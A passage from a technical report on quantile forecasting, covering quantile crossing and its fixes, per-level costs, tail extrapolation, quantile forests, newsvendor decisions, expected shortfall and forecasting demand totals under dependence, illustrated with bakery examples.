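&\big[L_{t_1}(y,q_1)+L_{t_2}(y,q_2)\big]-\big[L_{t_1}(y,q_2)+L_{t_2}(y,q_1)\big]\\
&\quad=(t_2-t_1)(y-q_2)-(t_2-t_1)(y-q_1)\\
&\quad=(t_2-t_1)(q_1-q_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The outcome $y$ cancels, so the bakery saves 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 loaves of loss every day. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order sorts a list of any length, and every swap lowers the total loss. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of step-by-step argument to prove the result for any set of levels.

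The formula also explains why crossing is most common away from the middle of the data. Suppose a forecaster fits the same kind of model at two levels, minimising the training loss at each. Exchanging the two fitted models cannot lower the total training loss, since each is the best at its own level. By the formula, the exchange changes the total by $t_2-t_1$ times the sum of the higher-level predictions minus the lower-level ones. That sum therefore cannot be negative, so the quantiles are in order on average over the training data. In a linear model, the average prediction is the prediction at the average input, so the two fitted lines cannot cross there. The guarantee weakens if the forecaster stops training early, as is common with neural networks.

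Lower loss does not by itself mean that the quantiles are closer to the truth, but Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon proved that too. Let $\hat Q$ be an estimated quantile function, $Q^*$ the same function after sorting, and $Q_0$ the true one. For any $p\ge 1$ and any input,

$$\left(\int_0^1|Q^*(\tau)-Q_0(\tau)|^p\,d\tau\right)^{1/p}\le\left(\int_0^1|\hat Q(\tau)-Q_0(\tau)|^p\,d\tau\right)^{1/p}.$$

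This result, the rearrangement theorem, holds for any sample size and any way of estimating the quantiles, even with a misspecified model. For finite $p$ above 1, the improvement is strict if $\hat Q$ falls over some range of levels while $Q_0$ rises throughout. If noise is the only cause of crossing, sorting does not change the large-sample distribution of the estimates, so confidence intervals that were valid before sorting remain valid.

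The theorem applies to the error across all levels together, but sorting can make the forecast at a single level worse. Suppose the true quantiles are 110 loaves at level 0.8 and 120 at a higher level, and the model forecasts 112 and 105. Sorting reduces the total error from 17 loaves to 13, but raises the error at level 0.8 from 2 to 5. A bakery that stocks at level 0.8 would have done better with the unsorted forecast.

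Isotonic regression instead finds the ordered list closest to the original in squared distance. It averages neighbours that are out of order, so 121 and 118 both become 119.5. Fakoor and colleagues prove that this also lowers the total pinball loss. For two neighbours, the reduction is at least half that from a swap, and can be larger than the swap's if the outcome falls between the two forecasts. But equal quantiles at levels 0.8 and 0.9 imply a one in ten chance that demand will be exactly 119.5 loaves. Chernozhukov and colleagues prefer sorting because true quantile functions usually rise steeply, and sorting did significantly better in a numerical example based on their own data.

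Computing time rarely rules out either method. The number of steps in isotonic regression is proportional to the number of levels, and sorting needs slightly more. Even so, *TabICLv2*, the tabular model described earlier, sorts its 999 quantiles by default, because graphics processors sort very quickly and its predictions rarely cross. Some general-purpose time series models also sort their nine quantiles.

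Sorting makes forecasts consistent but not necessarily right. In the earlier example of straight lines that meet at $x$ = −2, suppose the forecaster trained on inputs above −1 and the true spread never falls below 0.5. At $x$ = −2 the true 0.9 quantile is −1.36, but the lines for all levels give −2, which half of outcomes exceed. Sorting changes nothing there because the forecasts are equal. At $x$ = −2.2 the lines have crossed, and sorting produces an 80% interval 0.26 wide, while the true interval is 1.28 wide.

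Sorting quantiles automatically can also hide signs that the model is misspecified. Chernozhukov and colleagues regard crossing that comes from the model's form as an obvious sign of misspecification, and propose a test for it. They draw a confidence band around the unsorted quantile function and reject the model if the sorted function leaves the band. The test takes little computation but is conservative, so it will miss some misspecified models.

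### Preventing crossing during training

A forecaster can instead minimise the total pinball loss subject to the condition that the quantiles stay in order. Fakoor and colleagues trace this approach to several papers, including one by Bondell, Reich and Wang (2010). In a linear model with inputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap between neighbouring levels is $d_0+d_1x_1+\dots+d_px_p$. Its smallest value is $d_0$ plus all the negative coefficients among $d_1,\dots,d_p$. Requiring that value to be at least zero, which is one condition per pair of neighbouring levels, prevents crossing at every input in the range. A neural network has no such simple condition, so the forecaster has to enforce the order at a finite set of chosen inputs, and the quantiles can still cross elsewhere.

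Constraints that prevent crossing can improve or reduce accuracy. Fakoor and colleagues note that they may reduce overfitting and so give better accuracy than sorting afterwards. But the wider the range over which lines must not cross, the closer to parallel they have to be. In the example, the true spread grows sixfold between $x$ = 0 and $x$ = 10. If the forecaster forbids crossing anywhere above $x$ = −4, the gap between the 0.1 and 0.9 lines can grow at most 3.5-fold between those inputs. Some of the quantiles must then be wrong at inputs where unconstrained lines would have fitted perfectly.

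Penalties are easier to use with neural networks. Fakoor and colleagues add a term to the loss that grows with the amount by which a lower-level quantile exceeds a higher-level one. The term can also penalize gaps smaller than a set minimum. It discourages crossing but doesn't prevent it, so they also use sorting or isotonic regression to order the predictions. This step can be applied after training or built into the network. If it is built in, training adjusts the weights to suit the ordered predictions.

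Another option is to have the network output the lowest quantile and the gaps between neighbouring levels, with a function such as the exponential to keep every gap positive. Adding the gaps one by one to the lowest quantile gives quantiles that cannot cross at any input. But an error in the gap between 0.3 and 0.4 shifts every quantile from 0.4 upwards unless other gaps compensate. Positive gaps also suit continuous quantities better than quantities such as the daily sales of a spare part, where many of the true quantiles are equal because sales are zero on most days.

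### What each extra level costs

The computation needed to add a quantile level depends mostly on how much of the model the levels share. In *Probabilistic Forecasting*, Hasson, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model for each quantile level and each future time step, so the levels shared nothing. They used gradient-boosted trees, which build a prediction from many small decision trees. With this approach, a daily forecast for four weeks at nine levels needs 252 models, and trying 50 settings for each takes 12,600 training runs.

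Fitting all the levels in one boosted model saves little computation. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on a general-purpose model for tabular data, explains that the XGBoost library adds one tree for every quantile in each round of training. Training computation therefore still grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels.

Adding levels takes much less computation with a neural network that has several outputs, because the levels share every layer except the last. If the last layer receives 512 numbers and the network reuses it for each day of the forecast, each extra level adds 513 weights. The table compares lists of nine, 99 and 999 levels.

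| Levels | Outcomes outside the lowest and highest quantiles | Observations needed to expect ten above the highest | Separate models for 28 days | Weights in the shared last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% | 100 | 252 | 4,617 |
| 99 (0.01 to 0.99) | 2% | 1,000 | 2,772 | 50,787 |
| 999 (0.001 to 0.999) | 0.2% | 10,000 | 27,972 | 512,487 |

TabICLv2 has about 28 million parameters, so even half a million weights for 999 levels would be under 2% of the total. Its developers trained all the levels together on about 35 million synthetic data sets, which took 24.5 GPU-days. Training a separate model of this kind for each level would have taken about 67 GPU-years.

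Extra levels take little compute, but their forecasts are not necessarily accurate. The third column of the table applies however the forecaster trains the model. Extreme levels also have little influence on the shared layers. As the previous section showed, a small error in a quantile raises the expected pinball loss in proportion to the density at that quantile. For a normal distribution, the density at the 0.999 quantile is less than a hundredth of that at the median. A network that minimises the unweighted sum of the losses will therefore give up accuracy at 0.999 for a small improvement in the middle. A forecaster who cares mainly about the extremes can give those levels more weight or train a separate model for them.

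### Between and beyond the listed levels

A model that outputs a fixed list of quantiles gives no forecast at other levels until the forecaster adds a rule for them. Between two listed levels, the usual rule is linear interpolation, which works well for smooth distributions even with nine levels. For the bakery's normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 19.4 loaves, the midpoint of the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles is only half a loaf above the true 0.85 quantile.

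The error can be much larger when the distribution has two peaks. Suppose demand is normal with standard deviation 10, and its mean is 200 if there is a street market and 100 if there isn't. If the chance of a market is 15%, the 0.8 quantile is 116 and the 0.9 quantile is 196. A straight line between them gives 148 for the 0.84 quantile, but the true value is 123. A list of 99 levels includes 0.84, so it avoids this particular error.

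Beyond the ends of the list, the forecaster has to assume a shape for the tail. TabICLv2 uses an exponential tail above its highest level:

$$Q(\tau)=Q(0.999)+\beta\,\ln\frac{0.001}{1-\tau}.$$

It estimates the scale $\beta$ from the 20 highest quantiles and treats the lower tail in the same way. If those quantiles are exactly right for a standard normal distribution, the formula gives 3.90 for the 0.9999 quantile, slightly above the true 3.72. For a heavy-tailed generalised Pareto distribution with scale 1 and shape 0.25, it gives 27.2, below the true 36.0. The 0.9999 quantile depends on an assumption about the family of distributions that the 999 outputs don't require.

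With these additions, TabICLv2 has a complete distribution, and its developers give exact formulas for the CDF and the density. They also estimate the mean by averaging the 999 quantiles, whereas nine quantiles would give only a crude estimate. In their early experiments, training with pinball loss and averaging the quantiles gave a lower root mean squared error than training on squared error.

### Learning the whole quantile function

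Some methods avoid a fixed list of levels by making the level an input. In an implicit quantile network, each training step draws a random level between 0 and 1, feeds it to the network, and applies the pinball loss at that level. Simultaneous quantile regression uses the same idea. After training, the network can predict the quantile at any level. Averaged over all levels, the training loss is half the CRPS, so minimizing it also fits a distribution. The quantiles can still cross unless the network's design forces the output to rise with the level. If levels are drawn uniformly, only one training step in a hundred uses a level above 0.99.

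A monotone spline guarantees that the quantiles stay in order. The network outputs a starting point and non-negative slopes for a chain of line segments, so the resulting quantile function never decreases. Gasthaus and colleagues (2019) combined such splines with a recurrent neural network. TabICLv2 also joins its quantiles into a chain of segments, but only after training.

Statisticians have a similar method for linear models. Sottile and Frumento replace the separate coefficients at each level with smooth functions of the level. In one of their examples, the fitted quantile function is

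$$Q(\tau\mid x)=-0.79\ln(1-\tau)+(0.12\tau+0.43\tau^2+0.68\tau^3)\,x.$$

Both parts rise with $\tau$, so the quantiles cannot cross when $x$ is positive or zero. The method fits the numbers by minimising the pinball loss integrated over all levels. For more complicated functions, whose quantiles may still cross, the method adds a penalty and increases it until the crossing disappears.

In their simulations with 300 observations and 99 levels, smooth coefficient functions cut the share of observations with crossing from 99% to 11%, and the penalty removed the rest. Accuracy also improved, but not everywhere. For one fixed set of inputs, the mean squared error of the 0.9 quantile was 0.24 with separate levels, 0.18 with penalised smooth functions, and 0.59 with a normal distribution whose mean and spread depended on the inputs. The normal distribution's error was mostly bias. At level 0.975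 with 600 observations, separate levels and smooth functions had about the same error, 0.18. The smooth functions had less variance but could not follow the tail as well. Smoothing across levels therefore also trades some bias for lower variance, but it assumes less than a normal distribution does.

### Reading quantiles from groups of past outcomes

Quantile forests, which Meinshausen introduced in 2006, estimate the distribution from past outcomes instead of from a formula. A decision tree divides the training data into groups with similar inputs. An ordinary forest averages the outcomes in the group that matches a new case, while a quantile forest keeps all of them and averages their CDFs across the trees. The forecaster can read any quantile from the averaged CDF without further training, and the quantiles cannot cross.

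The Level Set Forecaster of Hasson and colleagues applies this idea to any model that predicts a single number:

1. Train the model as usual and record its prediction for each training example.
2. Sort the examples by prediction and divide them into groups of some minimum size.
3. For a new case, find the group whose predictions are closest to the new prediction, and use the outcomes in that group as the forecast distribution.

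Neither method can forecast a value above the highest outcome in the training data. Both also depend heavily on the mean, so they can miss differences in spread. Suppose the bakery has two equally common kinds of day, both with normally distributed demand and a mean of 100 loaves, but with standard deviations of 10 and 30. Their true 0.9 quantiles are about 113 and 138. The Level Set Forecaster puts both kinds of day in the same group and forecasts about 126 for each. A quantile forest may also fail to separate them, because it chooses its groups to reduce squared error around the mean.

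Hasson and colleagues compared the Level Set Forecaster, using XGBoost as its underlying model, with a quantile forest on ten tabular data sets. The Level Set Forecaster was faster on seven, and on one of the larger ones it took 15 seconds while the quantile forest took 104. It had the lower pinball loss on six data sets at level 0.95, but at level 0.05 it had the lower loss on only three and tied on two. Its 90% intervals covered between 76% and 95% of outcomes, depending on the data set, so users would need to check their calibration before relying on them.

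They also compared the Level Set Forecaster with direct quantile forecasting on six collections of time series. The direct method used boosted trees, with a separate model for each level and time step. Its scaled pinball loss, averaged over levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, was 6% to 22% lower than the Level Set Forecaster's on four collections. The Level Set Forecaster had the lower loss on the other two by a much wider margin, with 0.050 against 0.148 for electricity use and 0.015 against 0.028 for a mixed set of daily series. The two methods used different tree-boosting libraries as well as different losses, so the training target may not explain all of these differences.

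The observations in a regression tree can also be grouped by minimizing the pinball loss or the CRPS. *Efficient Distributional Regression Trees Learning Algorithms for Calibrated Non-Parametric Probabilistic Forecasts* (Duchemin and Obozinski, 2026) presents fast algorithms for both. For each input, dividing $n$ observations takes time at most proportional to $Mn\log n$ with the pinball loss at $M$ levels, and proportional to $n\log n$ with the CRPS. Training a tree on the whole distribution therefore scales better than training it on many quantiles.

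A tree trained on CRPS can overfit because the CDF of a small group fits its own members too well. Duchemin and Obozinski correct for this by scoring each observation against the CDF of the others in its group, which multiplies the group's average CRPS by $n^2/(n-1)^2$. The factor is larger for smaller groups (1.56 for five observations), so the tree stops growing earlier. In a simulation with 600 observations and very deep trees, the 90% intervals covered 73% of outcomes without the correction and 87% with it.

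The two authors then tested several kinds of forest on six real data sets. For each data set, they trained the forests on 1,000 observations and repeated the experiment 300 times. The table shows the average CRPS, computed from 19 quantiles, where lower is better.

| Data set | Quantile forest | Separate trees per level | Shared trees, 19 levels | Shared trees, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.93 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1.88 |
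| GPU | 104.35 | 155.27 | 97.15 | 94.83 |
| Turbine | 1.31 | 1.88 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Cycle | 4.11 | 4.43 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Red wine | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| White wine | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Shared trees trained on 19 levels did at least as well as the quantile forest on every data set, so choosing groups with a loss that depends on the whole distribution seems to help. The poor results for separate trees are harder to interpret, because each level had only five trees, while each shared forest had 100, and averages over five trees are much noisier. Duchemin and Obozinski attribute the poor results to the difficulty of learning extreme quantiles in isolation. When they used two forests of 50 trees, one for the lower levels and one for the upper, the results were close to those of the single shared forest on five of the six data sets.

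Direct and distribution forecasting are most alike in the large tabular models. TabPFN, the family that includes TabPFN-3, outputs probabilities for intervals with fixed edges, the binned form of forecast described earlier. *FIRE* (2026) describes the density as constant within each interval. TabICLv2 also has a constant density between neighbouring quantiles once it joins them with straight lines, but it predicts the edges of the intervals and fixes the probability of each at 0.001.

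The evidence on which version works better is mixed. In early experiments with TabICLv2, training on quantiles gave a lower root mean squared error than training on intervals. But on regression data from the TabArena benchmark, TabPFN-3 had the lowest average pinball loss over levels 0.1 to 0.9, ahead of TabICLv2, XGBoost, a quantile forest and linear quantile regression. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 also differ in architecture and training data, so this ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the output type.

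## Theory: which decisions need more than a few quantiles

Precision, crossing and computing time determine how well a forecaster can estimate a set of quantiles, but whether those quantiles are enough depends on the decision. Some decisions need only one quantile, while others depend on how large the outcomes beyond it are, or on the total over several days.

### A decision that needs one quantile

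Suppose a bakery sells loaves for €5 that cost €0.50 to make, and throws away any left over. It misses out on €4.50 of profit for each loaf it is short and loses €0.50 for each loaf it throws away. Choosing how many loaves to bake is a newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy. In 1888, Edgeworth studied a version in which a bank chooses how much cash to hold against withdrawals.

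Let $b$ be the cost of being one unit short and $h$ the cost of one unit of surplus. With an order $q$ and demand $y$, the total cost is

$$b\max(y-q,0)+h\max(q-y,0)=(b+h)\,L_\tau(y,q),\qquad \tau=\frac{b}{b+h}.$$

The cost is a multiple of the pinball loss, so the best order is the quantile of demand at level $b/(b+h)$, which is 0.9 for the bakery. The bakery needs no other information about the distribution to choose its order. *Distributionally robust stochastic programs with side information based on trimmings* (2020) accordingly treats the problem as quantile regression at that level. If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, as in most of the examples below, the best order is 125.6 loaves.

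The quantile is still the best choice when the cost isn't proportional to the number of loaves, as long as the cost belongs to the wider class of losses described earlier, which use $g(y)$ and $g(q)$. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows that, conversely, the cost must belong to this class if a quantile at one fixed level is the best choice for every distribution.

With a fixed penalty for running out, no single quantile level is best every day. Suppose the bakery also loses €20 of goodwill on any day it runs out, however many customers go without. Setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero now gives $F(q)=0.9+4f(q)$, so the best order depends on the density as well as the CDF. The best order is the 0.93 quantile when demand has a standard deviation of 20, and the 0.96 quantile when the standard deviation is 5. A model trained at any single level would give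 the wrong order on at least one of these days.

### What one quantile leaves out

Suppose the bakery's oven holds only 110 loaves, and the owner wants to know what a larger one would save. The derivative of the expected cost $C(q)$ is $(b+h)(F(q)-\tau)$, so an order $q$ below the best order $q^*$ costs more by

$$C(q)-C(q^*)=(b+h)\int_q^{q^*}\big(\tau-F(y)\big)\,dy .$$

For normal demand this is €7.23 a day. The 0.9 quantile alone isn't enough to calculate it, but a few quantiles are enough to approximate it closely, because the formula uses the CDF only between 110 and 125.6 loaves. Joining the quantiles at levels 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with straight lines gives €7.46.

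The expected cost of the best order itself depends on the far tail, through a quantity called the expected shortfall:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\tau=\frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 Q(u)\,du .$$

For a continuous distribution, this is the average outcome among those above the quantile. At level 0.9 it is 135.1 loaves for the bakery. The number of loaves it falls short by, averaged over all days, is $(1-\tau)(\mathrm{ES}_\tau-q^*)$, or 0.95. The average surplus is $q^*-\mu$ plus that shortage, where $\mu$ is mean demand. Multiplying by the two unit costs and using $(b+h)(1-\tau)=h$ gives

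$$C(q^*)=h\,(\mathrm{ES}_\tau-\mu),$$

or €17.55 a day. The quantile is enough to choose the order, but predicting its cost also takes the mean and the expected shortfall. A forecaster who trained on pinball loss can estimate the average cost over past days from the average loss, but not the cost for a particular Saturday.

Banks use expected shortfall for a similar reason. Two portfolios with the same value at risk may each lose more than €10 million on one day in a hundred, but the average loss on those days might be €11 million for one and €40 million for the other. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that expected shortfall, unlike value at risk, responds to the severity of losses beyond the quantile.

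Training a model to output expected shortfall is harder than training it to output a quantile, because no loss function has its smallest expected value at the expected shortfall for every distribution. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) credits this result to earlier papers by Weber and by Gneiting. A small example proves it. Portfolio A always loses 10. Portfolio B loses 20 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of 10, measured as the average loss over the worst tenth of outcomes. If a loss function had its smallest expected value at 10 for each portfolio, it would also have its smallest expected value at 10 when a coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds, because its expected value is then the average of the two. But the expected shortfall under the coin toss is 12.5, because the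 worst tenth consists of a 2.5% chance of losing 20 and a 7.5% chance of losing 10.

Some loss functions, however, evaluate the quantile and the expected shortfall together. *A Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework* (2017) builds a regression method on them, so direct forecasting can produce both. A forecaster can also forecast the quantile first and then model the mean of the outcomes beyond it. Either way, the expected shortfall estimate depends on the few observations beyond the quantile.

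The joint losses also help compare forecasts. Fissler and colleagues reused the artificial weather system described earlier, treating its outcomes as 250 daily returns. The "climatological" forecast, which ignores each day's information, could pass a traditional test of whether a single model is correct. Comparing its joint scores with those of the informed forecast distinguished the two.

One quantile also doesn't determine the probability of exceeding a different threshold. If the 0.9 quantile is 125.6 loaves, the chance of demand above 150 can be anything from zero to almost 10%. For the normal distribution, it is 0.6%.

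Costs may also change after training. If the price of flour rises and a loaf costs €1 to make, $b$ falls to 4, $h$ rises to 1, and the best level becomes 0.8. The best order is then 116.8 loaves, and staying with 125.6 would cost 8% more than necessary. A forecaster with a full distribution can read off the new quantile, while a model trained only at 0.9 needs retraining. A list of quantiles is enough if it includes the new level or if the new level falls between two on the list.

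### The distribution of a total

A shop that receives a delivery every few days has to stock for the total demand until the next one. If demand on two days is independent, the distribution of the total is the convolution of the two daily distributions. For whole-number demand,

$$P(Y_1+Y_2=s)=\sum_{k}P(Y_1=k)\,P(Y_2=s-k).$$

Suppose a shop sells 0, 1 or 2 units of a product per day, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two-day total is 2 if the shop sells 0 then 2, 1 then 1, or 2 then 0, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.29. We can calculate the probabilities of the other totals in the same way.

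| Total over two days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Probability of this total or less | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The 0.9 quantile of the total is 3. Each day's 0.9 quantile is 2, so adding the daily quantiles gives 4, one unit more than the shop needs. Adding the daily medians gives too little, because each is 0 and the median of the total is 1.

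For normal distributions, convolution takes almost no computation, because the means and variances add. In general, convolving two distributions with $N$ possible values each takes about $N^2$ multiplications. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) is much quicker, with a number of steps that grows as $N\log N$. It converts each distribution into a list of numbers, multiplies the lists position by position, and converts the product back into probabilities. With 10,000 values, $N^2$ is 100 million and $N\log_2 N$ is about 133,000. For $n$ days with the same distribution, the forecaster can convolve the one-day distribution with itself to get the two-day distribution, do the same with that to get four days, and so on. *A Fast and Accurate Numerical Method for the Left Tail of Sums* (2024) therefore puts the total computation at about $\log_2 n$ times these figures.

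The FFT has two numerical drawbacks. First, if the list is too short for every possible total, the FFT adds the probabilities of the totals that don't fit to those at the start of the list. With places only for totals of 0, 1 and 2, the example would give 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29, because the probability of 3 is added to that of 0 and the probability of 4 to that of 1. Adding zeros to the end of each list prevents this. Second, rounding errors can be larger than extremely small probabilities, for which direct convolution is more accurate. These errors hardly matter for a shop that stocks at level 0.99.

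### Uncertain delivery times

The time until the next delivery, or lead time, is often uncertain too. If it is independent of demand, the distribution of total demand is an average of the totals for each possible lead time, weighted by their probabilities:

$$P(S=s)=\sum_n P(N=n)\,P(Y_1+\dots+Y_n=s).$$

Suppose the shop waits either one day or three days for a delivery, with equal probability. The average wait is two days, as in the example above, but the chance that demand exceeds 3 units is 7.9% instead of 4%. To meet demand in 95% of cases, the shop now needs 4 units instead of 3, which it could not work out from daily quantiles alone.

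Insurers do the same calculation when they add up a random number of claims of random sizes. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) compares simulation, which is easiest to program but usually slow, with a recursive formula and Fourier methods. *Aggregate fast accurate and flexible approximation of compound probability distributions* presents Python software that does such calculations with the fast Fourier transform.

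Lokad's *Working with uncertain futures* describes how this problem changed the company's supply-chain software. Lokad replaced mean forecasts with quantile forecasts in 2012 and found that it could no longer add its forecasts together. By 2015 its forecasting engine was producing probabilities, and the company later added a convolution operator to its programming language so that users could add, for example, an uncertain production time to an uncertain transport time. The operator assumes the two times are independent, which may be false if the same shortage delays both stages. This is a vendor's account of its own product and gives no accuracy figures.

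### When quantiles can be added

Quantiles add up to the quantile of the total at every level if the quantities are comonotonic, meaning that whenever one is higher, none of the others is lower. The busiest Monday then falls in the same week as the busiest Tuesday, the second busiest Monday in the same week as the second busiest Tuesday, and so on. Imamura and Kato (2025), in *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)*, proved that, for quantities with finite means, comonotonicity is also the only case in which the sum of the quantiles is never below the quantile of the total.

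The mean of any quantity is the average of its quantile function over all levels, and the mean of a total is always the sum of the means of its parts. Adding the parts' quantiles at each level therefore gives sums with the same average over all levels as the true quantiles of the total. If these sums are too high at some levels, they must be too low at others.

The levels at which the sum of the quantiles is too low depend on the distributions. For jointly normal quantities, adding quantiles overstates the total's quantile above the median and understates it below. But the sum can be too low even at high levels, as Imamura and Kato illustrate with quantities that take only two values. Suppose two machines each need a spare part in a given week with probability 4%, independently of each other. The 0.95 quantile is zero parts for each machine, so a workshop that added the quantiles would keep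 no spare parts. But the probability that at least one machine needs a part is 7.8%, so the 0.95 quantile for the pair is one part.

A forecaster who needs only one level needs only a weaker condition. Roughly speaking, *Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (2025) shows that the quantiles add at a given level if the quantities exceed their own quantiles together at levels just below it. Daily demand rarely meets this condition.

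### Dependence between days

Convolution is correct only if the days are independent. Suppose demand for loaves is jointly normal across days, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 each day. Mean total demand over seven days is 700 loaves whatever the dependence between days, but the spread of the total varies with that dependence. In the table, days $k$ apart have correlation $\rho^k$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring days.

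| Correlation between neighbouring days | Standard deviation of the total | 0.95 quantile of the total | Chance that the total exceeds 787 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 41 | 767 | 1.6% |
| 0 (independent) | 53 | 787 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 83 | 836 | 15% |
| 1 (perfect dependence) | 140 | 930 | 27% |

All four rows have the same distribution for each day, so a forecaster with a perfect density for every day would still not know which row applied. If the bakery assumed independence and the true correlation was 0.5, it would run out in 15% of weeks instead of 5%.

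Perfect dependence does not give the highest possible quantile either. Hanbali, Linders and Dhaene (2025), in *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform*, note that it is not always the worst case for value at risk, although it is for expected shortfall. The expected shortfall of a total is never more than the sum of the separate expected shortfalls, and a quantile never exceeds the expected shortfall at the same level. Each day's expected shortfall at level 0.95 is 141.3 loaves, so the weekly 0.95 quantile cannot be above 989 under any dependence. That limit is 202 loaves more than the quantile under independence, so a bakery that knew nothing about the dependence would need a lot of extra stock to be safe.

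Forecast errors can depend on each other even when demand does not. Suppose demand is independent from day to day and the bakery estimates its mean from ten days of records. If the estimate is five loaves too low, all seven daily forecasts are five loaves too low. If daily demand has a known standard deviation of 20 loaves, the weekly forecast error has variance 7 × 400 from daily fluctuations plus 49 × 40 from the error in the mean, so its standard deviation is 69 loaves. Convolving the seven daily forecast distributions gives only 55, even if each of them correctly allows for the error in the mean. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017) derive corrections for this problem in *On the calculation of safety stocks when demand is forecasted* and find that traditional formulas can make safety stock, the stock held above expected demand, up to 30% too low.

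The error can be much larger if demand drifts. Suppose each day's demand equals the previous day's plus a random change with variance $\sigma^2$, so the best forecast for every future day is today's demand. Inventory textbooks often multiply the variance of the one-day error by the number of days, which gives $7\sigma^2$. But errors grow with the horizon, and adding the variances for one to seven days ahead gives $28\sigma^2$. This is still far too low, because the first change affects all seven days, the second affects six, and so on. The true variance is

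$$(7^2+6^2+5^2+4^2+3^2+2^2+1^2)\,\sigma^2=140\sigma^2 .$$

Even if the distribution for every day is right, assuming the days are independent makes the standard deviation of the total less than half its true value.

The forecaster therefore has to get the dependence from somewhere else. A model that simulates whole sample paths includes it, so the forecaster can add up each simulated week and take the quantile of the totals. A copula can also link the separate daily distributions, an approach tested later in this report. In both cases, the accuracy of the weekly quantile depends on how well the dependence is modeled.

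### Turning a list of quantiles into a distribution

Many of the calculations above need a complete distribution for each day, which a forecaster with only a list of quantiles has to construct. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods. One is to choose a family of distributions and solve for the parameters that match the quantiles. Another is to fit the chosen family by minimising the weighted squared differences between its quantiles and the listed ones. The third is the interpolation with assumed tails described in the previous section.

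For a normal distribution, two quantiles are enough:

$$\sigma=\frac{Q(\tau_2)-Q(\tau_1)}{z_{\tau_2}-z_{\tau_1}},\qquad \mu=Q(\tau_1)-\sigma z_{\tau_1}.$$

In general, a family with $d$ parameters needs at least $d$ quantile levels. The choice of levels matters because some carry little information about certain parameters. For example, the median of a normal distribution does not depend on its spread, and quantiles near the centre of a Student-t distribution depend only weakly on how heavy its tails are.

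Interpolation usually causes only small errors, and the tails matter more. The simplest way to handle the tails is to clamp the distribution, moving every outcome beyond the outermost quantiles to the nearest of them. If the quantile levels run from 0.1 to 0.9, clamping a normal distribution reduces its standard deviation to 82% of its true value. The 0.95 quantile for seven independent days is then about 772 loaves instead of 787, and the bakery would run out in about 9% of weeks. Clamping a skewed distribution also shifts its mean. For exponential demand with a mean of 100, the clamped mean is 90.5, and the error in the total grows in proportion to the number of days.

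Other rules assume a shape for the tail beyond the last quantile. The table shows estimates of the 0.99 quantile for two distributions, computed from the true quantiles at levels 0.8 and 0.9.

| Rule for the upper tail | Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 20 | Exponential, mean 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp at the 0.9 quantile | 125.6 | 230.3 |
| Normal curve through both quantiles | 146.5 | 394.9 |
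| Exponential tail through both quantiles | 154.9 | 460.5 |
| True value | 146.5 | 460.5 |

Each assumed tail is exact for one distribution and wrong for the other. For quantile levels below 0.01 or above 0.99, Perez-Diaz and colleagues consider retraining more reliable than extrapolating from levels between 0.1 and 0.9. But retraining adds no extreme observations, so direct estimation still has the same precision problems.

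How much the tail matters also depends on the calculation. The distribution of the total over many independent days depends mostly on each day's mean and variance, so a tail with roughly the right weight may be good enough. Expected shortfall at level 0.99, however, depends almost entirely on the tail.

### Forecasting the total directly

A direct forecaster can avoid most of these problems by changing the target. To stock for a week, the bakery can add up demand over past seven-day periods and train a model to predict the 0.95 quantile of those totals. The totals reflect the dependence between days, and the model needs no copula, convolution or assumed tail. If the forecaster tests the model on later data, the errors also include those from estimating the mean.

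Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan (2021), in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, measured the variance of past errors in the forecast total over the lead time, instead of building it up from the errors for single days. In inventory simulations, this gave better service levels than the approximations based on daily errors, and data from a US retailer supported the result. The method still needs an assumed distribution shape to turn the variance into a quantile, which training on pinball loss would not.

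Forecasting quantiles of totals directly requires a separate target for every horizon. If deliveries can take between one and 28 days, a forecaster who wants nine quantile levels for each total needs 252 outputs. If planners also want totals that begin on any future day, such as demand from day 10 to day 16, the 28 days contain 406 possible periods, which require 3,654 outputs. Totals across groups of products or shops add many more. A neural network can share most of its layers between these outputs, and Amazon's system, which a later section covers, forecasts totals over various periods in this way. With daily sample paths, the forecaster can add up any combination after training.

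Longer totals also leave less independent data. Three years of daily records contain 1,089 seven-day totals, but only 156 that don't overlap. For 28-day totals, only 39 don't overlap. Neighbouring overlapping totals share most of their days, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent totals would. A model of daily demand can learn from every day, but it also has to learn the dependence between days.

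Separately trained forecasts of totals can contradict each other, as separately trained quantile levels can. The forecast 0.9 quantile of total sales over eight days may be lower than the one over seven, which is impossible because sales can't be negative. Sorting can fix this, but no equally simple step ensures that all the forecasts come from a single joint distribution.

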